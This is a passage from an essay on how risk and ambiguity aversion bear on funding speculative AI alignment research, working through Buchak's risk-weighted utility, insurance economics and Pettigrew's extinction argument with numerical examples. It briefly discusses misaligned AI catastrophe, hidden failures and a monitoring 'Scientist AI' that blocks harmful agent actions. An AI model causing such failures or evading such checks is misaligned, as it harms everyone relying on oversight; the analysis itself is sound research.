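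Another difference is that the risk of illness can be spread across many people, while an AI catastrophe could happen to everyone at once. Healthy people can pay for the sick. Lakdawalla and colleagues show that treatments would have no separate insurance value if people could buy perfect insurance that paid cash whenever they fell ill. After a catastrophe that affected everyone, nobody could pay the claims. This makes prevention more important to a risk-averse funder than it is in medicine.

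But it also makes the extra weight much harder to measure. A sick person in the medical estimates keeps 80 percent of their income, which limits how much more an extra dollar can do for them. After an AI catastrophe people might have almost nothing, and there is no comparable limit. The 50 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate the insurance value of alignment research, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

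### Whether alignment research pays most in rich futures

The climate results suggest a possible problem for the insurance argument. Alignment research matters most if AI becomes very powerful, which could also make the world very rich. If AI progress stalled, the world would be poorer, and alignment research would be of little use. Advances in AI could therefore play the same role as productivity growth in the climate models.

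Suppose a speculative agenda has a 5 percent chance of turning a catastrophe into a success:

| Future | Probability | Background outcome | Expected gain from the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 0.4 | 50 | 0 |
| Powerful AI, mainstream methods succeed | 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| Powerful AI, mainstream methods fail | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | | 60 | 1 |

The agenda helps only if AI is powerful, and that kind of future is richer on average, with a mean background outcome of 67 compared with 50 if progress stalls. But within that kind of future, the agenda helps only in the catastrophe, which is the worst outcome. Its covariance with the background outcome is −60, with +6.7 coming from the difference between stalled and powerful AI and −66.7 from the difference between success and catastrophe. The agenda is still a hedge, because the wealth that AI might bring offsets only a tenth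 of the negative contribution.

The climate simulations had a different result because most of their rich futures remained rich despite the damage. Some alignment research is similar. Suppose that when mainstream methods fail, a series of expensive mistakes leaves the world at 90 instead of 0. The average background outcome is then 78, and research that prevented the mistakes would pay off in futures that were already better than average. With these probabilities, the covariance between the research's payoff and the background outcome is positive whenever the failure leaves an outcome above 75. Under square-root utility, a small gain has negative insurance value if the failure leaves an outcome above about 69. So research on survivable failures may add to risk, as may work that makes AI more useful when nothing goes wrong, even when research on catastrophes reduces it.

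Richer futures also matter to a funder who is indifferent to risk, because success is worth more in them. If success with powerful AI were worth 200 instead of 100, the agenda's expected gain would double from 1 to 2. To avoid the mistake Prest describes, a funder should average the gains over all these futures, including the richest, before deciding whether to add anything for insurance.

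## Giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability

If people think the value of the future has no diminishing returns, concave evaluation gives them no reason to give up expected value for insurance. They can still be averse to risk by using risk-weighted evaluation, which keeps the value of each outcome the same but gives worse outcomes more weight and better outcomes less.

### How the rule works

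In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares two people who would each rather have $50 than a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a concave utility function, which fits Alice but misdescribes Bob, who only dislikes the gamble.

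Buchak's alternative starts from a less familiar way of calculating expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, imagines someone choosing between a dull but stable job, worth 4 units of utility, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of failing (worth 1), a 50 percent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 percent chance of great success (6) and a 1 percent chance of amazing success (7). The calculation takes the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well:

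1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

The start-up narrowly wins. But someone who cares more about how things go if they go badly might give the improvements less weight than their probabilities. Buchak therefore puts each probability through a risk function, r. If the outcomes are x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, the *risk-weighted expected utility* is

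REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never decreases as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person in Buchak's sense has a convex r, which gets steeper as p rises. For example, r(p) = p² reduces the start-up's value to 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, below the stable job's 4. With the same r, the coin flip is worth only $25 to Bob.

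Buchak defends the rule as an account of how people choose means to their ends. On Buchak's view, someone deciding what to do needs to know how much they value each outcome and how likely each one is, but they also need to decide how willing they are to accept a worse minimum for a chance of something better. Neither their utilities nor their probabilities settle that, and expected utility theory assumes everyone must settle it in the same way. The risk function is also different from pessimism, since a person with r(p) = p² doesn't think bad outcomes are likelier than the evidence suggests.

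Concave utility can also imply strange choices. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If people who maximize expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were, then they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so concave utility poorly explains why people avoid small gambles.

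### When the only outcomes are catastrophe and success

Let a catastrophe be worth 0 and a success 1, and let P be the probability of success. With linear utility and r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is P². Raising P by a small amount d adds about 2P × d to this value. A sure gain of d, which improves every outcome by d, raises expected value by the same amount but adds d to the risk-weighted value. So a small rise in the chance of success counts 1.8 times as much as an equal sure gain when that chance is already 0.9, the same when it is 0.5, and 0.6 times as much when it is 0.3.

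The multiplier is the slope of the risk function. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, calls it the marginal risk weight and argues that it is often easier to work with than the risk function. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states of the world, ranked from best to worst. With r(p) = p², the best state gets a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of its probability, and the worst gets 0.0199, nearly twice its probability. If 90 of the states are successes, preventing one more catastrophe turns the 91st state into a success, and that state has a weight of 0.0181. If only 30 are successes, it improves the 31st state, which has a weight of 0.0061. The gain is smaller in the second case because the 69 remaining catastrophes still fill the worst positions, which have most of the weight.

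Risk aversion can therefore lower the value of a long shot when failure is already likely. The two earlier funders both give an agenda a 5 percent chance of working if mainstream methods fail, but they put the mainstream chance of success at 0.7 and 0.3. The agenda's backup value is 0.015 for the first and 0.035 for the second. With r(p) = p², the agenda adds 0.715² − 0.7² = 0.021 for the first funder and 0.335² − 0.3² = 0.022 for the second. The pessimist still values the agenda slightly more, but risk aversion has removed nearly all of the difference. This is awkward for supporters of speculative agendas, who tend to be pessimists about mainstream methods, because the same pessimism that raises an agenda's backup value weakens the case for adding an insurance premium.

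*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes *existential insurance*, which lowers a small chance of something terrible, from an *existential lottery ticket*, which raises a small chance of something wonderful. Suppose the terrible event is worth −100 and the wonderful one 100, each with a probability of 0.1, and anything else is worth 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible event to the ordinary outcome, moving one point from the ordinary outcome to the wonderful event, and improving the ordinary outcome by 1.25 all add 1 to the expected value. With r(p) = p², the insurance adds 1.81 to the risk-weighted value, the improvement to the ordinary outcome adds 1.00, and the lottery ticket adds 0.21. An alignment agenda is like the insurance when success is very likely and like the lottery ticket when success is very unlikely.

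How much this matters depends on what else the funder could buy. A gain is sure only if it is good even when a catastrophe follows, as when a charity relieves suffering this year. The agenda keeps its advantage over research that only makes a success better. If the agenda and such research have the same small expected value, r(p) = p² makes the agenda worth about twice as much, whatever the chance of success. As under concave evaluation, agendas that turn the same catastrophe into the same success keep their ranking, because r(p) never decreases as p increases.

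More risk aversion doesn't always mean more insurance value. With r(p) = p² and a 0.7 chance of success, a small increase in that chance counts 1.4 times as much as a sure gain of the same expected value. The figure is 1.47 with p³, but only 0.4 with p¹⁰. In the limit, a person considers only the worst possible outcome, so an agenda that leaves any chance of catastrophe adds nothing.

Easwaran extends Buchak's rule to allow infinite weight on the worst position without ignoring the others. One risk function he considers is −log(1 − p). With two outcomes, an agenda that has a chance q of working after mainstream methods fail adds a value of −log(1 − q), or about 0.051 when q is 5 percent. This value is the same for both funders because it depends only on the proportion of catastrophes the agenda would prevent. But any sure gain, however small, would beat the agenda because it would also improve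 the worst outcome, which has infinite weight.

### Catastrophic, mediocre and good futures

In the earlier three-outcome example, the futures worth 0, 60 and 100 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value without any research is

0 + 0.8² × 60 + 0.5² × 40 = 48.4,

compared with an expected value of 68. Project L, which turns some catastrophes into mediocre futures, raises the chance of getting at least 60 from 0.80 to 0.81. It adds (0.81² − 0.80²) × 60 = 0.97. Project M, which turns some mediocre futures into good ones, raises the chance of getting 100 from 0.500 to 0.515, and adds (0.515² − 0.500²) × 40 = 0.61. Project N turns catastrophes into good futures.

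| Project | Gain in expected value | Gain in risk-weighted value | Insurance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| N | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

L is worth about 1.6 times as much as M, compared with 2.3 times under square-root utility, and the three projects rank in the same order. If catastrophe were much more likely, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, L would be worth nearly four times as much as M, but it would add only 0.49, less than a sure gain of 0.6. So risk aversion can make a funder prefer research on catastrophes to research on mediocre futures while lowering the value of both.

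The weights depend on how the outcomes rank, so a catastrophe worth a millionth of a unit gets the same weight as one worth a hundredth. This avoids the instability of logarithmic utility, but it also limits what insurance can add. The slope of p² is never more than 2, so with linear utility a gain can't count for more than twice its expected value. That is far too little to change the linear view's ranking when the mediocre future is a civilization confined to our solar system. In that case, M is worth about 15,000 times as much as L on the linear view, and about 9,500 times as much with r(p) = p².

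The 1.6 figure holds only if 60 measures the value of the mediocre future directly. If 60 instead means that this future is as good as a 60 percent chance of the best one and a 40 percent chance of extinction, then a funder with r(p) = p² should enter it in the formula as 0.6² × 100 = 36. L then adds 0.58 and M adds 0.97, which reverses their order.

This reasoning also assumes that catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. If some futures in which humanity survives would be worse than extinction, the extra weight goes to them instead. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used this point to argue that risk-averse altruists might favor extinction.

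### Why two gambles can be worth more together

With linear utility and a convex risk function, two gambles together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. They are worth exactly that sum when they are what Schmeidler calls *comonotonic*, meaning that no change of state raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. This result goes back to Yaari's *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (1987), which developed a theory of this kind with linear utility, and to Schmeidler's *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989).

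The 100 states show why a combination of two gambles is worth at least the sum of their separate values. A convex risk function gives a fixed list of weights, and a gamble's value is the weighted sum of its outcomes when the largest weight goes to its worst state, the next largest to its second worst, and so on. Assigning the same weights in any other order gives a total at least as high. In the combination, the weights follow the combined outcomes, from worst to best. That order may differ from each gamble's own, so each gamble contributes at least its separate value. If both gambles rank the states in the same way, the combination is worth exactly the sum of their values.

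If the family choosing between a wood stove and an efficient heater uses r(p) = p², the stove's 0.2 chance of $1,000 is worth 0.04 × $1,000 = $40 on its own, and the heater's 0.8 chance of $250 is worth 0.64 × $250 = $160. But the family already faces a 0.2 chance of losing $2,000, which has a risk-weighted value of −$720. Adding the stove raises this to −$360, while adding the heater raises it to −$560. The stove therefore contributes $360, nine times its value on its own. The heater contributes $160, the same as its value on its own, because it pays off in winters that are already good.

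Like the stove, research that pays off in bad states gets credit that research for good states doesn't. But the theorem compares the research's contribution with its risk-weighted value on its own, which can be tiny for a long shot. It doesn't guarantee that the contribution will exceed the research's expected value. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 and an agenda raises it by 0.015. The agenda pays off only in catastrophes, so it is as good a hedge as it could be. It contributes 0.0092, about 40 times its risk-weighted value on its own but well below its expected value of 0.015.

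Either kind of risk aversion can make people prefer to hedge. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2023) shows that under expected utility, people favor mixing gambles that move in opposite directions only if their utility function is concave. With linear utility, the preference has to come from how they weight the states.

### Charities that succeed in different circumstances

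Buchak uses the theory to ask whether a donor with $200 should support one charity or two. Each $100 does 1 unit of good if the charity is ineffective and 2 if it is effective. Because the good done is proportional to the money, a donor who maximizes expected value will give all $200 to the more promising charity. If the two are equally promising, splitting the gift makes no difference to its expected value.

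Suppose each charity has an even chance of being effective. Any way of dividing the $200 does 3 units of good in expectation. With r(p) = p² and no other uncertainty, giving everything to one charity is worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. Splitting the money is also worth 2.5 if the charities always succeed or fail together, 2.625 if they are independent, and 3 if exactly one is certain to succeed. A risk-averse donor would still split the gift if one charity were slightly less promising.

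Research programs fairly often have opposed success conditions. Buchak's example is medical research on Alzheimer's disease or cancer, where different programs depend on different claims about the cause. The same is true of alignment agendas that depend on opposite answers to a question such as whether good behavior carries over to stronger systems.

This argument for splitting assumes that the world without the donation is equally good in every state. If it isn't, one charity may insure against a risk that already exists. In Buchak's example, both charities distribute vitamins. Charity A's vitamins work against a disease that may or may not be present, and Charity B's improve the lives of people who are already healthy. If the disease would make the world 3 units worse, a risk-averse donor should give everything to A. Suppose the disease has an even chance of being present, and B's vitamins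 work only if it is absent. The world's risk-weighted value is then 1.25 if the donor gives all $200 to A, 0.75 if they split it, and 0.25 if they give it all to B, although the expected value is 1.5 in each case.

Alignment funding is much closer to the vitamin case, since catastrophe is possible whatever one funder does. A risk-averse funder should therefore first ask which research best insures against catastrophe, and spread money over many agendas only as far as that improves the insurance. The background risk also depends on what other donors fund.

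Buchak mentions another limit, based on work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. If the background is spread widely enough and has large enough tails, giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value offers at least as good a chance as the alternatives of reaching any given level of total good. Risk-averse and risk-neutral donors would then make the same choice.

### When the probabilities are unknown

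Everything so far has assumed known probabilities, which alignment funders don't have. Many people are also averse to *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about what the probabilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Daniel Ellsberg's standard example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both choices.

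A rule called α-maximin takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities consistent with the evidence, and an ambiguity-averse person gives the lowest more weight. Suppose the lowest gets a weight of three-quarters and the highest one-quarter. The chance of drawing black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, so a bet on black with a prize of 1 is worth 1/6. So is a bet on yellow. But whatever makes one bet worse makes the other better, so someone who holds both has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning. Together the bets are worth 2/3, twice the sum of their separate values.

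Buchak shows that charities can cancel each other's ambiguity in the same way. Suppose nobody knows whether A has a 0.25 or a 0.75 chance of being effective, but B's chance is known to be high if A's is low, and vice versa. This could happen if the two charities depended on rival scientific models, so that evidence for one model would raise the first charity's chances and lower the second's. With the same weights, giving $200 to either charity is worth 2.75, while splitting it between them is worth 3. If B's chance is unknown but unrelated to A's, splitting is also worth only 2.75.

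For alignment, suppose the chance that mainstream methods succeed could be either 0.5 or 0.9. The last column applies the three-quarters rule to the overall chance of success:

| Chance that the agenda works if mainstream methods fail | Average backup value | Value to an ambiguity-averse funder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent in either case | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 0 or 10 percent, unrelated to the mainstream chance | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
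| 10 percent if the mainstream chance is 0.5, and 0 if it is 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |

In the first row, the agenda helps most if mainstream methods are weak, which is the case this funder worries about. In the second, the funder gives most weight to the possibility that mainstream methods are weak and the agenda is worthless. A speculative agenda's chances are usually very uncertain, so ambiguity aversion greatly lowers its value unless its premise is opposed to the mainstream's. The premise is opposed in the last row, and the agenda's value rises by half.

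Ambiguity aversion can also cancel the effect of risk aversion. In Buchak's comparison of programs, an ambiguity-averse person prefers a steady improvement to existential insurance if nobody knows how much the insurance lowers the chance of the terrible event. A risk-averse person prefers the insurance, so the choice of someone with both attitudes depends on which is stronger.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies both Buchak's rule and ambiguity aversion to estimates for actual causes. Its model has eight states of the world, which differ in whether hens can suffer greatly, whether shrimp can, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. Under Buchak's rule alone, projects to prevent such a catastrophe were at least five times as cost-effective as the best alternatives if their effects lasted 10,000 years or more.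 When the model also included ambiguity aversion, the riskier of two such projects lost much of its value, and at high levels of ambiguity aversion it was worse than doing nothing. A safer project, with a good chance of having an effect and little chance of backfiring, could remain clearly worthwhile. Speculative alignment research looks more like the riskier project, though the estimates rest on many guesses.

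### The sure-thing principle

The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, states in which two options have the same result shouldn't affect the choice between them.

The economist Maurice Allais found a common violation of expected utility theory. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets. One option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. The other pays $5 million on ten of those tickets and nothing on the remaining one. Most people choose the chance of $5 million if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, but choose the certain $1 million if those tickets pay $1 million under either option. Expected utility theory can't allow both choices, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option is chosen, but a convex risk function can allow both.

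The same thing can happen with alignment research. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that another developer builds the decisive AI system, in which case nothing the funder does will matter. In the remaining cases, success has a probability of 0.3 and catastrophe 0.1. A safety project would turn a tenth of those catastrophes into successes, and a second project would make every outcome in the remaining cases better by 0.05, including the catastrophes. With r(p) = p², their values depend on how the other developer would do:

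| | Safety project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| The other developer would succeed | 0.0181 | 0.0140 |
| The other developer would cause a catastrophe | 0.0061 | 0.0080 |

The funder should choose the safety project in the first row and the second project in the second row, although neither project affects what the other developer does.

This weighting can also make a funder's plans unstable. A funder who is sure that the other developer would succeed chooses the safety project. If the other developer then drops out, the chance of success becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the safety project would raise it to 0.775. That is worth 0.038, less than the second project's 0.05, so the funder now wants to switch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this inconsistency over time is the most widely discussed worry about theories that reject the sure-thing principle. Another worry is that people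 who follow these theories will sometimes refuse free information, which would be harmful in a field that needs better tests.

Buchak replies that people choose between whole gambles, and may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as its minimum payoff. In the second Allais choice, one option guarantees $1 million and the other doesn't. The 89 tickets matter because they are part of that guarantee, so someone who wants a high minimum can make both popular choices without confusion. Her theory also keeps a restricted form of the principle, which applies when the states run in the same order from worst to best under every option. In *Risk and Rationality*, the book that the *Precis* summarizes, she argues that none of the arguments for expected utility shows that it is the only rational rule.

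Defenders of expected utility can try to explain the Allais choices by regret. Someone who gambles and wins nothing might regret having turned down a sure million, which makes that outcome worse than just having nothing. This explanation is plausible for lotteries but hard to apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to feel regret.

At least for a funder who values outcomes linearly, the insurance argument can't avoid this objection. Principi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that gives no extra credit for combining perfectly opposed gambles must be expected value. So for this funder, the research has insurance value only if its value can depend on what happens in states it doesn't affect.

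A funder who accepts Buchak's theory still needs a risk function, and it isn't obvious whose to use when the money is for everyone's benefit. Buchak considers the donor's attitude, the attitudes of the people the donor hopes to help, and a single correct attitude for everyone. She expects many of these answers to favor aversion to risk and ambiguity, because many people have both. But she also says that people commonly give small chances of a large gain more weight than their probability, as buyers of lottery tickets seem to. A funder who adopted that attitude might value a project above its expected value even when success was very unlikely, but for the chance of a large gain rather than as insurance.

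## Research that may not help when needed, or may do harm

The examples so far have counted an agenda as successful only if it would prevent a catastrophe after mainstream methods failed. But a researcher who gives an agenda a 5 percent chance of success may mean only that it has a 5 percent chance of producing a method that works. To prevent a catastrophe, people would also have to notice that they need the method and use it in time. The research also costs money whether or not it ever helps, and some research could make the worst outcomes more likely.

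### From a working method to a prevented catastrophe

A method that developers plan to keep in reserve prevents a catastrophe only if every condition in this table holds. The numbers are illustrative, and each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream methods fail | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The research has produced a working method | 0.05 | 0.015 |
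| Someone notices the failure | 0.60 | 0.009 |
| Enough time remains to switch | 0.50 | 0.0045 |
| Developers adopt the method | 0.50 | 0.00225 |

A funder who stopped at the second row would put the backup value at 0.015, almost seven times too high. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because every developer whose systems could cause a catastrophe has to switch to the method. If five such developers decided independently, each would need an 87 percent chance of switching to give a 50 percent chance that all five would.

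Long chains can also make the value look too small, if someone estimates each condition separately and forgets that they tend to hold together. Suppose half of all failures are visible, such as an accident that people survive, and half are hidden. Someone always notices a visible failure, and there is then an 80 percent chance that enough time remains and an 80 percent chance that developers switch. After a hidden failure, each of the three chances is only 20 percent. The averages are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, but the chance that all three conditions hold is

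0.5 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.324,

compared with 0.15 in the table. The backup value is then about 0.005 instead of 0.002.

Visible failures account for about 99 percent of this value, so a method kept in reserve would do very little about the hidden failures that worry Wentworth. Governments might also shut down the dangerous systems after a visible failure, and then the method would prevent less harm than the calculation assumes.

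Some research agendas could help even if nobody notices a failure. If a Scientist AI checked every action of an ordinary agent, it could block harmful actions that the agent's training failed to prevent. Developers would have to adopt it before they had seen mainstream methods fail, when they would have less reason to pay for it. But even a 20 percent chance of adoption would give a backup value of 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003, compared with 0.00225 in the table.

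Because the probabilities multiply, raising the chance that a later condition is met can be worth as much as raising the chance that the research succeeds. If the chance that developers adopt the method rose from 50% to 100%, its backup value would double, as it would if the research were twice as likely to succeed. Better tests for misalignment would help every backup method by making failures easier to notice.

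### Why more risk aversion may not mean more spending

For small gains, a low chance of success reduces a research agenda's expected value and its insurance value in the same proportion, but only if costs are ignored. The funder pays those costs in every state of the world, including those where a catastrophe happens anyway.

Economists have studied this problem since 1972, when Ehrlich and Becker distinguished two ways of reducing a risk. *Self-insurance* makes a loss smaller, and *self-protection* makes it less likely. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich give sprinklers as an example of self-insurance, because they limit fire damage, and stronger locks as an example of self-protection. High-quality brakes do both, because they prevent some accidents and make others less severe.

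Research on limiting the damage a misaligned system can do is self-insurance, while research on making misalignment less likely is self-protection. A backup agenda can be either, depending on what counts as the loss. It is self-insurance that usually doesn't work if the loss is the failure of mainstream methods, and self-protection if the loss is the catastrophe itself, because it makes the catastrophe slightly less likely. The agenda's value is the same under both descriptions, because the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

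Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion leads people to spend more on self-insurance but not necessarily on self-protection. If someone with wealth w spends x to reduce the probability p(x) of losing L, their expected utility is

p(x) u(w − L − x) + (1 − p(x)) u(w − x).

Spending more makes the loss less likely but leaves the person poorer if it happens anyway. By contrast, reliable self-insurance leaves people better off after a loss, as long as it saves more than it costs.

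Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, describe how economists treated the result as a paradox and spent two decades looking for the exact conditions that produce it. In the simplest case, utility is quadratic, so only the mean and variance of wealth matter. Risk aversion then increases spending on self-protection if the probability of loss is below one-half, and decreases it if the probability is higher. For a loss of size L with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)L², which is largest when p is one-half. Cutting the probability from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore reduces the variance, but cutting it from 0.8 to 0.7 increases it.

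Risk-weighted evaluation with r(p) = p² had the same threshold because it is equivalent to subtracting the variance from the expected value. If success is worth 1, catastrophe is worth 0, and P is the probability of success, the expected value is P and the variance is P(1 − P). Subtracting the variance gives P − P(1 − P) = P², which is the risk-weighted value.

With other utility functions, risk aversion can discourage spending even when a loss is fairly unlikely. Suppose the outcome is 100, or 20 if things go badly, and a project costs 1 in every state and lowers the probability of the bad outcome by 0.0125. The price is fair because it equals the expected gain, 0.0125 × 80 = 1. A funder with logarithmic utility would pay for the project if the probability of the bad outcome were below about 26 percent, but a funder with a constant relative risk aversion of 4 would pay only if it were below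 about 9 percent. The second funder's threshold is lower mainly because a more cautious funder gives more weight to the cases where the project fails and leaves 19 instead of 20.

Pessimism about mainstream methods therefore also weakens the case for an insurance premium here, at least when the cost makes a catastrophe worse. The more likely a catastrophe is, the more likely the funder is to pay and still end up in the worst state.

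### Insurance that may not pay

Ordinary insurance has the same problem if the insurer might not pay a valid claim. Schlesinger and Schulenburg (1987), in *Risk Aversion and the Purchase of Risky Insurance*, give an example in which a loss has a 20 percent probability and the insurer charges 30 percent more than it expects to pay out. If the insurer always pays, the best level of cover rises steadily with risk aversion, from 52 percent of the loss to 95 percent. If it fails to pay one claim in ten, the best level rises to about 77 percent and then falls, because very cautious people worry about losing the premium as well as suffering the loss.

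Schlesinger and Schulenburg warned against overstating this result. The fall began only at levels of risk aversion well above realistic ones, and the chances of nonpayment they used also seemed unrealistically high for an insurance company. But a speculative research agenda with a 5 percent chance of working has a 95 percent chance of failing, which is the equivalent of nonpayment.

In a smaller example with payment that unlikely, the outcome is again 100, or 20 with probability 0.2. A hedge costs 1 in every state and pays 50 in one of every ten bad cases, so its expected payment is 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1, which equals its price.

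| State | Probability | Without the hedge | With the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things go well | 0.80 | 100 | 99 |
| Things go badly and the hedge fails | 0.18 | 20 | 19 |
| Things go badly and the hedge pays | 0.02 | 20 | 69 |

With logarithmic utility, the hedge raises expected utility from 4.283 to 4.291, so the funder buys it. With a constant relative risk aversion of 4, the funder refuses, because the hedge lowers the worst outcome from 20 to 19 and pays too rarely to make up for it. The next table gives the sure outcome that each funder would consider as good as the gamble, and the share of the hedge that they would most like to buy:

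| Relative risk aversion | Without the hedge | With the full hedge | Best share to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 72.5 | 73.0 | 74% |
| 2 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 45% |
| 4 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 21% |

The full hedge stops being worthwhile at a risk aversion of about 2.7, but even the most cautious funder in the table would buy about a fifth of it, paying 0.2 for a chance of 10. A small purchase barely lowers the worst outcome, and the first few units of a payout do the most good. Extremely cautious funders therefore have reason to fund some unreliable research, though less than other funders would.

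A funder who uses r(p) = p² and linear utility would buy the whole hedge, because it raises the risk-weighted value from 71.2 to 71.8. With r(p) = pᵏ, the funder would refuse the hedge only once k reached about 14.

Clarke's *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (2011) proves the general result for expected utility. If the price of an unreliable hedge equals its expected payment, every risk-averse person should buy some of it but never full cover, and the best amount falls to zero as risk aversion grows without limit. If the price is higher, demand is highest at intermediate levels of risk aversion, because the price deters people who are indifferent to risk and the unreliability deters very cautious people. The model extends Doherty and Schlesinger's (1990).

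Clarke wanted to explain why poor farmers buy so little weather insurance. These policies pay out according to readings at a weather station, so a farmer can lose a crop to pests or a local storm and receive nothing. In one set of trials in India, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought cover, although most named rainfall as their biggest risk. The most risk-averse farmers seemed to buy the least. Clarke argues that low demand could be a rational response to expensive, unreliable policies, whereas other economists had blamed mistrust, poor understanding or a lack of cash.

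He also gives a test for hedges sold at or above a fair price. A risk-averse person should buy one only if, on average, it leaves them better off in the states where they suffer the loss. The hedge in the table passes because it costs 1 and pays an average of 5 when things go badly. If it paid 50 in only one of 60 bad cases and nothing in the rest, the average would be about 0.83. Buying it would then make the bad states worse on average, which no degree of risk aversion could justify.

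A funder can apply the same test to a speculative agenda. If mainstream methods fail, would the world be better off, on average, because someone had funded this agenda instead of spending the money on something else? An agenda that fails this test isn't good insurance, however much its premises differ from the mainstream's.

Schlesinger and Schulenburg also considered a money-back guarantee. If the insurer returned the premium whenever it failed to pay a claim, people who are more cautious would again buy more cover. Nobody refunds a failed research program, but a funder can avoid some of the loss by paying in stages and stopping when early results are bad. Researchers who leave a failed agenda may also bring useful skills and ideas to mainstream work.

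### What the research costs

Subtracting 1 from every outcome is a crude way to represent the cost of alignment research. If the worst outcome is extinction soon after mainstream methods fail, keeping the money wouldn't make that outcome much better for the funder. The hedge would then lower the outcome from 100 to 99 when things go well but leave the worst one almost unchanged, so very cautious funders would have little reason to refuse it. But funding the hedge would make the worst outcome worse if the money would otherwise have relieved suffering in the years before the catastrophe.

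Often the main drawback of speculative agendas is that they take some researchers and computing power away from mainstream work. If catastrophe and success are the only possible outcomes, this matters only because it reduces the chance that mainstream methods succeed. The funder can subtract that reduction directly from the backup value, and the result doesn't depend on attitudes to risk.

For example, suppose mainstream methods have a 0.70 chance of success, and moving researchers to a speculative agenda lowers it to 0.69. If the agenda has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe when mainstream methods fail, the overall chance of success rises to 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.7055, and the move is worthwhile. But if 5 percent is only the chance of producing a working method, and the later conditions in the first table also have to hold, the agenda's chance of preventing a catastrophe in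 those cases is only 0.75 percent. The overall chance of success is then 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.0075 = 0.6923, so the move makes a catastrophe more likely, and greater risk aversion can't justify it.

In the first case, the move would break even with a 0.016 drop in the mainstream chance of success, but in the second, with a drop of only 0.002. The later conditions therefore matter a great deal when a speculative agenda competes with mainstream work, and less when it attracts people and money that would otherwise go elsewhere.

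A backup can also do harm if it makes people less careful, as critics of solar geoengineering fear. A developer might build a more dangerous system because a speculative method seemed ready to control it. With the numbers above, an agenda that prevented 0.75 percent of catastrophes would do more harm than good if false confidence lowered mainstream methods' chance of success by 0.25 percentage points. Theoretical work on agency might also help people build more capable agents before anyone can align them.

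### If extinction isn't the worst outcome

Some futures could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that risk aversion may then favor extinction over survival.

He compares four futures by their total happiness minus their total suffering. One unit is a year of extraordinarily good life for one person.

| Future | Value | Probability |
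|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | almost 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation can lower or raise the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures change in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so lowering the chance of extinction has by far the highest expected value, about a billion good years of life.

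The result reverses with r(p) = p¹·⁵, a moderate level of risk aversion at which a person would be about as happy with a certain 35 units as with a coin flip between 100 and nothing. The weight of the happy future, the best outcome, falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future, the worst outcome, rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now has almost five times as much weight as the happy one, so a donation that makes both more likely does harm. With these probabilities, the ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.4.

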